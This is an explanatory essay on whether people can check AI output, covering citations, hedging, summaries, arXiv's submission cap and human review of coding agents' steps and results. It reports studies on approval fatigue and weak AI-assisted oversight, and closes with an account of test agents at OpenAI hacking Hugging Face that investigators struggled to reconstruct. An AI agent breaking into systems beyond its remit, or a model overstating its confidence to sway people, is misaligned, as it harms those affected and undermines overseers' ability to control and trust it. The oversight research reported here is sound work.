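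Length is a reasonable clue to whether a person knows the subject. A colleague who can talk about a claim for ten minutes has probably read the file, because someone who hadn't would soon run out of things to say. Length is much less useful for judging a language model's answer, because the model can write ten paragraphs just as easily about something it has made up.

Sources should be more useful because readers can open them, but a source may also reassure people who never open it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding and colleagues (2025) had people read a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have shown them that some citations were irrelevant, but people who were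 already suspicious may also have been more likely to check.

Outside experiments, few people seem to check an AI's sources. The Pew Research Center found that in March 2025, Americans who saw an AI summary in Google's results clicked on one of its sources in about 1% of visits. Many searches concern trivial matters, so the low rate doesn't prove complacency. But it does mean that readers can seldom catch errors by reading the cited sources.

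*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that sources helped more when 308 people answered questions with a chatbot's help. Explanations led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong, as in Bansal and colleagues' tasks. Sources led them to rely less on wrong answers. This is compatible with the other citation experiment, which measured how much people said they trusted an answer rather than whether they acted on it. A source can raise trust in general and still help people who open it to reject a particular mistake.

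### Hedged and confident wording

An answer's wording affects how much people rely on it and, unlike sources, doesn't require them to open anything. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer introduced by each of several dozen phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | People relying on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
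| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People respond to the difference between doubt and certainty, but the phrases in between convey confidence imprecisely. "Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" mean much the same, yet their reliance rates were 32 points apart. Some of that gap may be chance, because all the percentages are multiples of four, as they would be with 25 responses per phrase. Almost nobody relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure", but not relying on it would be a mistake if the AI were still right more often than the reader.

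An AI's hedging can improve people's decisions when the doubt is justified. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with answers from an AI search engine. When the AI expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges, such as "it's not clear, but", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

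The same hedge on every answer would be no more informative than the standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. Steyvers and colleagues instead reworded explanations to match the model's internal confidence, which narrowed the calibration gap and made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Confidence stated this way takes people very little effort to use as a check. But it can help only as far as the model's confidence tracks its mistakes, and an AI that is confidently wrong will mislead people more by sounding sure.

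An experiment at Stanford University seems to suggest the opposite. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) describes how Kailas Vodrahalli, Tobias Gerstenberg and James Zou asked people two-choice questions, such as which of two cities a landmark was in, and then showed them an AI's answer and confidence. For about half of the participants, the researchers exaggerated the AI's confidence, for instance by turning 70% into 80%. Those participants' final answers were about 2 to 6 percentage points more accurate across the four tasks.

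Exaggerating the AI's confidence helped because it corrected people's tendency to ignore good advice. They often changed their minds when the AI was 80% or 90% confident, but tended to disregard it at 60% or 70%, even when it was more likely to be right than they were. The AI outperformed the participants in these tasks, the same condition that made explanations look useful in the research Bansal and colleagues criticised.

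Simple arithmetic shows why the condition matters. When a person and an AI disagree on a two-choice question, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the AI is right in a share $r$ of disagreements, and exaggeration makes people switch to its answer in $k$ more of every hundred. The change in the number of right answers is

$$kr - k(1-r) = k(2r-1)$$

If $k$ is 10 and the AI is right in 70% of disagreements, people gain seven right answers and lose three, for a net gain of four. If the AI is right in only 40% of disagreements, they lose a net two. An AI that overstates its confidence would therefore do most harm to people who know more than it does, who may include an expert benefits officer on a claim about back injuries. People might also learn to discount an AI that always overstates its confidence, but a short experiment is unlikely to show this.

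### Twenty minutes of online research

People might catch more mistakes if they had enough time to investigate. Researchers at Modulo Research and several universities tested this in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), as part of work on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language.

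For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was to be right. They then read a long answer from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and gave new estimates. They knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time"; it was right on 75% of the questions. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave their last estimates. Half of the participants also had a list of AI-written questions to guide their research.

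After about 16 hours of research each, people with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. They would have done about as well by accepting every answer from the AI. Their confidence in the AI's answers rose during the research, even on questions where the AI was wrong. They moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so they were somewhat sensitive to the difference.

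Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. Many participants took it as a good sign when nothing they found contradicted the AI. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

That reasoning is partly sound. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and research turns up an apparent contradiction for 10 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Of the 80 answers with no contradiction, 65 are right, so a careful researcher should raise their confidence in those 80 from 75% to 81%. They should lower their confidence in the other 20 to 50%. Their average confidence in the 25 wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to 69%, because 15 of them would end at 81% and 10 at 50%. Unless the participants were too doubtful to begin with, the rise in their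 confidence suggests that they missed contradictions or gave too little weight to the ones they found.

The AI-written questions may have failed because too few of them were useful. Experts reviewed those written for the AI's twelve wrong answers and judged only 39% of them likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Some participants may also have worked through the list mechanically. One said that the AI's answer had matched everything the list led them to find, which is a weak test if the AI's own questions determined where they looked. People with the list also became less confident in the AI's right answers than people without it.

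In an earlier experiment by the same group, 192 people could question a chatbot freely, and half of them first saw its arguments for both possible answers. Those who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, compared with 75% for the chatbot alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer account of the work, reports that reading both sides made people more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Seeing both arguments at least lets people compare them, instead of reading only reasons to agree with one answer.

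Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a language model outperformed both people and models working alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more messages with the model were right less often, and those who exchanged none did best. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations. The pattern would also fit people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. That strategy works well while people know things the model doesn't, but it will catch fewer mistakes as models improve.

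These experiments tested non-experts on subjects where the truth is hard to find in 20 minutes. A practising lawyer would presumably have done better on the law of evidence. The benefits officer's file is also easier to search than the internet, because it contains the page with the answer.

### What developers ask of their models

AI companies now publish guidelines for their models' behavior that cover several of these issues. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to be thorough but to avoid uninformative or redundant text, because such text wastes people's time. A better reason, from the evidence on length, is that padding can also make people more confident in an answer than they should be.

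The 2025 versions of the Model Spec rank possible outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats calibrated confidence as part of honesty. The experiments on wording mostly support these aims. Under either document, a model shouldn't overstate its confidence to persuade people, even where the Stanford result suggests that doing so would make people's answers more accurate. That seems the safer policy for a general chatbot, which can't be assumed to know more than its user. But it leaves under-reliance unsolved, because people may still ignore advice that a model honestly gives with 65% confidence.

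The guidance on dependence is harder to compare with the evidence. The Model Spec warns against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, which is a different problem from accepting wrong answers. Anthropic's constitution is more relevant because it accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn to program. Many of Jones and colleagues' participants probably wouldn't endorse their reliance, because they followed an AI that they themselves rated as unreliable. But a model can't easily apply this standard during a conversation, when the user has shown no doubt and may be a poor judge of how much they rely on it.

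An instruction in either document to be clear or candid is not enough to make an answer easy to check. The benefits officer is still worse off with a calibrated two-page summary that omits the physiotherapist's letter than with a blunt one that links to page 131.

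## Do AI summaries relieve information overload?

AI summaries save people time, and people seem to decide about as well with an accurate summary as with the original sources. However, they often miss mistakes in summaries. AI also gives other people more to read and check.

With forty minutes for 180 pages, the benefits officer has 13 seconds per page. The two-page summary might take five minutes to read, leaving 35 minutes to look up anything doubtful. A good summary also removes the irrelevant details that can dilute the evidence that matters. Many professionals say AI saves them time. In a survey reported in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), scientists said it saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week.

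### Choosing a car with and without links

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) describes a spring 2023 experiment that compared AI search with ordinary web search. The researchers asked 90 people to choose SUVs for a delivery business by working out which car in each of five pairs had more cargo space for its length. Each person used either a search engine that returned links or an AI tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, that answered in prose. The researchers chose the fifth pair because the AI tool tended to get it wrong, giving one car's cargo space with the back seats up instead of folded down.

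| | Web search | AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Searches per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choices, first four pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Right choices, fifth pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

The small difference on the first four pairs could be due to chance. On the fifth pair, the tool's answer depended on how people worded the question. Of the 51 people using it, the 24 who got a right answer chose the right car, and the 27 who got a wrong answer chose the wrong one. None of the 27 questioned the cargo space figure, although it was oddly small for a large SUV. People rated the AI tool's results as no less reliable than the search engine's.

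Whether the time saved is worth the mistakes depends on how common and how serious the mistakes are. Suppose 5% of choices are as hard for the AI as the fifth pair. Over 100 choices, people using the AI tool would save 180 minutes and make about 2.3 more wrong choices on the hard pairs. The tool would be worth using if a wrong choice did less harm than losing about 78 minutes, which may be true of choosing a toaster but not of refusing a disability payment.

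The experiment also can't show that summaries relieve overload. People using links chose correctly more than nine times in ten, so they weren't overloaded, and the AI tool had little room to improve their decisions. A better test would give people more to read than they had time for.

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether marking uncertain figures helps. All 120 participants used an AI tool, this time built on the older GPT-3. One group saw no marking, a second saw figures in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the remaining figures in green. On the pair that the tool tended to get wrong, 26% of people chose correctly without marking, 53% with red only and 58% with both colours.

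The marking worked by prompting people to ask again. An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), looks at people who began by asking the tool for the whole comparison. On the difficult pair, 15 of 31 people with marking asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without it. On an easy pair, 5 of 24 with marking and 2 of 19 without it did so. People therefore did most of their extra checking where it was needed, whereas Bo and colleagues' highlighting of improbable words may only have made people more cautious in general.

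But the conditions were favourable. The researchers chose a pair of cars for which the model assigned low probabilities to its mistakes, and they gave the tool the correct figures for any follow-up question. Even so, more than 40% of people who saw the marking chose the wrong car. Outside the laboratory, a follow-up question may produce the same mistake, and a figure that the model gets wrong with high confidence would appear in green.

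### Learning less and clicking less

Comparing two cars on two figures takes little understanding. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) studied what people learn when they research a topic, in seven experiments with 10,462 people. According to the abstract in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), people risk developing shallower knowledge from an AI synthesis than from web links, even when both contain the same core facts. Melumad and Yun's explanation is that people who use links have to find and combine sources themselves.

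The strongest evidence comes from a study described in infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). In it, 1,501 people rated advice without knowing whether the writers had researched it with AI or web search. They found the advice based on AI less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that the writers' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so people with more at stake might learn more from a summary. The results also don't show that people learn less per minute. If summaries halve the time needed, as they did for the car buyers, someone could spend the time saved reading further. Shallow knowledge may be enough for the benefits officer to make a routine approval, but it would make it harder to explain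 a refusal to a claimant or judge whether a recommendation makes sense.

Few people read beyond the summary. Athena Chapekis and Anna Lieb of the Pew Research Center, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*, found that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% without one. As an earlier section noted, people clicked on a link inside the summary in about 1% of visits.

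Summaries may not have caused the whole gap, because Google may show them more often for questions that a short answer can settle. People also clicked on no result in 85% of the visits without a summary, so most weren't reading the sources anyway. On these figures, summaries stopped people from checking sources in at most about seven visits in a hundred.

*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that about 60% of Google searches now end without a click to an outside website. But it also associates the use of language models with more exploration of the web by individuals. Some people may use a chatbot to find out what to look for and then read about it on the web.

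### Overstated findings and faulty news answers

A summary can mislead even if every sentence has some basis in the source. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee examined whether chatbots' summaries of research make broader claims than the originals. For instance, a summary might state that an exercise programme reduces back pain when the paper reported only that it did so in 40 patients. Three of the models they tested, including ChatGPT-4o, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases.

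Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, which gives a total of 4,900 summaries, reports that chatbots were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify. This overstates the evidence, because the underlying figure of 4.85 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If people overgeneralised in 10% of their summaries, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that chatbots did so in 35%, or three and a half times as often. If people did so in 40%, the chatbots' rate would be 76%, less than twice as high. The difference is large in either case.

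Asking the chatbots to be accurate roughly doubled their tendency to overgeneralise. An officer who adds "be accurate" to a request may therefore get a less cautious summary and trust it more. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages may no longer hold, but the trend gives no reason to assume that the problem disappeared by itself.

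A broader claim can be true. The exercise programme may well help most people with back pain, but a reader of the summary can't see that the evidence comes from 40 patients. Peters told Live Science that generalisation "can seem benign, or even helpful", until you realise it has changed the meaning of the research.

Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the resulting report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem.

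The headline of The Sofia Globe's *Study* says that assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time", but that figure includes accurate answers with missing or misleading sources. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems affected 20%, which is still a high rate for people who rarely open the sources.

Gemini also raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The audit didn't test people using ordinary search on the same questions, so it can't show whether they would have been better informed.

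The assistants were already improving. ASIS International reports that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in a BBC study from February 2025 to 37% in the later round. The models have changed again since then, so the audit is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it goes wrong now.

### What disappears along with the volume

Spatharioti and colleagues point out that a list of web search results shows whether sources agree and who published them. A car buyer who sees two different figures for the same car's cargo space has a reason to find out why they differ, but the people who used the AI tool saw only one figure and had no such reason.

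Summaries can therefore remove warning signs along with the excess pages. Some of the details that make a file tiring to read are also reasons to be careful, such as two doctors who disagree, an unclear test result or a three-year-old report. A summary that states that the man can walk 200 metres makes that fact stand out to the officer far more than it did in the file, but it leaves out the physiotherapist's letter.

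This explanation fits the evidence, but neither the car experiment nor Melumad and Yun's work isolates it. A direct test would give everyone a summary with the same conclusion, mention the conflicting evidence in only half the summaries, and count how often people went back to the sources.

Officers can make up for losing these prompts without going back to skimming. Suppose ten of every hundred recommendations are wrong. An officer who skims each file for ten minutes comes across conflicting evidence in six of those ten cases and corrects five. An officer who spends five minutes on each summary instead comes across no conflicting evidence, but saves 500 minutes. Giving every recommendation the two-minute check from the earlier example would use only 200 of those minutes and catch eight of the ten errors. But nothing in the summary would prompt the officer to make these checks.

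### Does AI add to the total?

A summary passes Simon's test if people read it instead of the original, because it then absorbs more information than it produces. But people also use AI to write, and someone else has to deal with the result. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages.

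The clearest figures on the extra work come from science. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% of the 637 scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25% had a smaller one. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

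A longer list of ideas doesn't necessarily cause overload. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a year may do better choosing from fifty than from twelve if it can tell which are promising. If it can't, the longer list will make the good ideas harder to find. The survey didn't measure which of these is happening. It also relied on scientists' own reports and recruited them through online panels, which may attract frequent users of AI.

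Checking AI output takes up part of the time that AI saves. Among scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking and 46% spent more than a quarter. A typical scientist who saves seven hours a week therefore probably spends between 42 minutes and an hour and three quarters of that time checking. Most still gain considerable time, but they mainly use it for more research, which gives others more to check.

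The burden of checking AI output depends on the field. Codreanu told Hall that a mathematical proof can be checked against formal rules, while a predicted protein function has to be tested in a living system. AI can therefore relieve a mathematician of some of the checking as well as the writing. In biology, faster predictions may just leave more of them waiting for laboratory tests. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls this a "validation bottleneck".

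Liao and colleagues found that scientists followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of their requests, by asking for clarification, checking or revision, and did so more often when the task required greater expertise. They may have checked some of the remaining output outside the chat, by reading a paper or running code, so chat records give only a partial view of how much checking people do.

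### A limit on new papers

The pressure on readers is easy to see at arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before journals have reviewed them. Volunteer moderators screen the submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by an average of about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the next two. Those in September 2026 also led to almost 9,000 support requests, or about 22 for every hundred papers.

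On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Boboris explains that people used to face a practical limit on how fast they could produce papers, so moderators had to restrain only the few who went well beyond it. AI has made that limit uncertain, and Boboris calls the new rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

Gault (2026) covered the decision for 404 Media under a headline about "AI slop", but the number of submissions doesn't show how many are poor. AI also helps people finish good papers faster, and many more good papers would strain moderators too, because they have to look at both kinds.

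Avasthi (2026) objects that the rule ties the pace of published science to the time volunteers have available instead of to how much science people are doing. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. The cap is crude because it blocks a researcher's third paper whether it is good or bad. It may encourage authors to choose their best work, but it doesn't help moderators tell good papers from bad.

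The submission limit may not reduce the volume of papers much either. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having members take turns submitting.

SocArXiv, a similar site for the social sciences, tried a narrower restriction. Its director, Cohen (2026), says it turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to ease the pressure on moderators while it wrote a new policy.

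AI could lengthen the benefits officer's file in the same way. If clinics and employers use it to write longer letters, the file might grow from 180 pages to 360 while the summary stays at two, so the officer wouldn't notice the difference until they had to check something. If a check then took four minutes instead of two, the break-even error rate would double from 2.5% to 5%. With a system that errs on 4% of claims, checking used to save the officer time overall, but it would now take longer than letting the mistakes through.

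## Can people check AI work that is long or done in many steps?

People often miss errors in an AI agent's work, even when they check it and feel sure it is right. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running programs, changing files or sending messages, as well as answer questions. Most of the evidence comes from programmers because they were among the first to use agents widely.

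Suppose the benefits office replaces its recommendation system with an agent. For each claim, the agent requests missing records from clinics, writes to the claimant, updates the database and drafts a decision. The officer has to approve or refuse steps as the agent proposes them, and review the finished file. A careful final review can't make up for careless approvals, because some steps don't show up in the finished work. For example, the decision may be sound even if the agent emailed the claimant's medical records to the wrong clinic.

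It is also hard to approve steps well while doing other work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people have to pursue their own goal while judging each step's accuracy, safety and possible consequences. In the classic flight-simulation experiments, this kind of divided attention made people miss failures.

### Approving each step

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This can be reasonable if the action is harmless, such as opening an ordinary file. But developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, possibly because heavy users both hear about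 more problems and have more approval prompts to get through.

Reading an approval prompt closely doesn't always help, because the prompt may not contain what the person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script to run.

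The number of prompts is a problem too. If the benefits agent takes 20 steps per claim and the officer handles 40 claims a day, the officer would get 800 prompts a day. At ten seconds each, they would take more than two hours.

People approve nearly all such requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 93%. As with overridden drug alerts, neither figure shows that people have stopped paying attention. If one step in 1,000 is harmful, a user who judged every prompt perfectly would approve 99.9% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. But people can also reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way.

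An experiment in the same announcement gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like alert fatigue. But unless the timing was random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

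The testers worked in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting an automatic check that replaces most of the prompts. That check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Also requiring the testers' approval would have stopped only six more. An earlier version of the check did less well on real cases, missing 17% of 52 agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

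As people gain experience with an AI agent, they approve fewer steps individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic suggests they had moved from approving every step to watching and intervening when necessary.

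That is plausible, but people may interrupt an agent without having spotted a danger. The most common reasons were to give the agent missing technical information or corrections (32%) and to stop it when it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with agents from the start. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, because they could come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep working.

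Whether experienced users are complacent depends on what a check would achieve. Suppose one step in 1,000 is harmful and a ten-second look catches 13.6% of them, the rate in Anthropic's experiment. By the earlier break-even formula, looking saves time only if a harmful step wastes more than about 20 hours on average. Sending medical records to a stranger might take that long to put right, but overwriting a draft letter wouldn't. Most prompts probably concern steps more like overwriting the letter. When Anthropic had its own model classify nearly a million actions by agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

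### Reviewing the finished work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how well people review an agent's work. Each of 36 programmers used a coding agent for six short tasks and had to get the code through an automatic test before handing it in. The researchers had told them that the test covered only basic functions. The agent's first attempt was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the test in two, and passed the test but contained a defect in the other two. One of the 72 attempts at these last two tasks produced no usable result, which left 71 cases.

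In one task, the agent wrote a program to total a customer's charges, but the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily expose the error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero.

| What participants did | Cases, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required test | 65 |
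| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%), including two without a targeted check. They rarely failed because they hadn't checked at all. The biggest drop came between checking something and checking a relevant risk. In 23 cases, participants only did things like rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. One explained that after running the tests, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". In five cases, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

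Participants rarely realized they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high as when they had fixed the defect, so a manager who asked whether they were sure would have learned little.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the defect, so the gap doesn't prove that slower reviews would have caught more. Knowledge of the programming language seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which fits the earlier evidence that knowing the subject matters more than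 knowing about AI.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They made extra checks as often as before, but more of those checks were relevant and they interpreted the results better. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

Seeing the agent fail may also have made people more careful, but only until it next completed a task correctly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the 11 cases came from six people.

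The catch rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so 39% isn't a general rate for code review. Nobody reviewed code without an agent, so it's unclear whether people were less careful with the agent's work than they would have been with a colleague's. But the result does show that an assumed catch rate can be far too optimistic. The earlier calculation for the benefits office assumed that a two-minute check catches 80% of errors. If it catches only 39%, the break-even error rate rises from 2.5% to 5.1%.

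Over a long project, work that nobody has properly checked can make later work harder to check. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) followed 43 software engineering students through a semester-long team project. Some accepted the AI's designs and code until they couldn't understand the system they had built, and so relied on the AI even more. These accounts come from surveys and focus groups, so they don't show how common the problem is. The benefits officer could have a similar problem with a claim that has been open for a year, because they would have to reconstruct a year of the agent's earlier decisions before judging its latest one.

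### When AI helps people review AI

A second AI system could help people review the work. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Many items resembled decisions that someone overseeing AI might face, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a model is lying. At least three people judged each item without help, and at least three judged it with each kind of help. The most common answer counted as the group's answer.

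One kind of help showed people up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model, each with a short reason. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. But on the items the model got wrong when it answered alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

These figures are consistent because people did better on the items the model got right. The model was wrong on 34.7 of every 100 items. Without help, people got 36.7% of those right, which is 12.7 items. Their other 49.8 right answers must have come from the 65.3 items the model got right, so their accuracy on those items was 76.3%. The same calculation gives 83.6% with help.

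| | Share of items | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 65.3% | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| Model wrong | 34.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All items | 100% | 62.5% | 61.7% |

Per 100 items, the groups with help gave about 4.8 more correct answers where the model was right and 5.6 fewer where it was wrong. A person whose job is to correct the model is useful only when it is wrong, and the groups with help did much worse on those items.

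The second kind of help used Google's Gemini model, which split each item into smaller questions and left people to answer those on which its confidence was low. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one set of items, the model answered 96% of the smaller questions, so people were again mostly reviewing its work.

The danger for oversight is clearest in the items about agents' plans. People recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, but 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help. Their accuracy on safe plans rose with help. Both changes may partly reflect what signal detection theory calls a change of criterion, in which people needed more evidence before they called a plan unsafe.

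A more accurate model could make the problem harder to notice. If people's accuracy on right and wrong items stayed as in the table, showing them the model's suggestions would raise their overall accuracy whenever the model was right more than about 69% of the time. If the model was right 95% of the time, overall accuracy would rise by about 6 points, but people would get only about 10 of the model's 50 errors per 1,000 items right, compared with 18 without the suggestions.

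Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so they don't establish that the help caused the differences. The advice people saw could also have been worse than the answers used to score the model. For two sets of factual questions, the scored model could search the web but the assistant couldn't. On one of these sets, accuracy was 26.3 points lower with Sonnet's suggestions than without them, perhaps partly because the advice was poor.

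Giving people several answers to choose from did not solve the problem. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right. On two of the datasets, people picked the right answer from the list only 11% and 16% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice from three. People couldn't see which answer the model preferred, so the wrong answer must usually have looked more convincing.

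An earlier study by an overlapping team found less harm. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed people a model's two likeliest answers to questions on which it was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. So this help didn't stop people from correcting the model, but it didn't clearly help them do so.

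Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone had already found similarly disappointing results in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise. Combinations also tended to do better when people alone were more accurate than the AI. The experiments mostly used older AI systems, but the same difficulty remained with the newer models that Shi and colleagues studied.

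People and models make different mistakes, so combining their answers could improve accuracy. In Shi and colleagues' data, unaided people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0% of items, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The researchers tried to make that choice automatically, mostly from how confident each side was, in 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures. On average, the result was 0.3 points worse than using whichever of the two was more accurate overall.

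### More records than anyone can read

Some work is too long for people to review directly. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three people spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out what the agents had done. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

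Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Even if each had only a million tokens, or very roughly 750,000 words, reading them all once at 250 words a minute would take 65,000 hours, or more than ten working years for each of the three investigators.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Three people could read a thousand pages in six days at about 56 pages each per day, but checking them was much harder because a short extract from a transcript often made little sense without the surrounding material. The analysis was also often hard to understand and didn't always highlight the most important findings. In one case, an agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.

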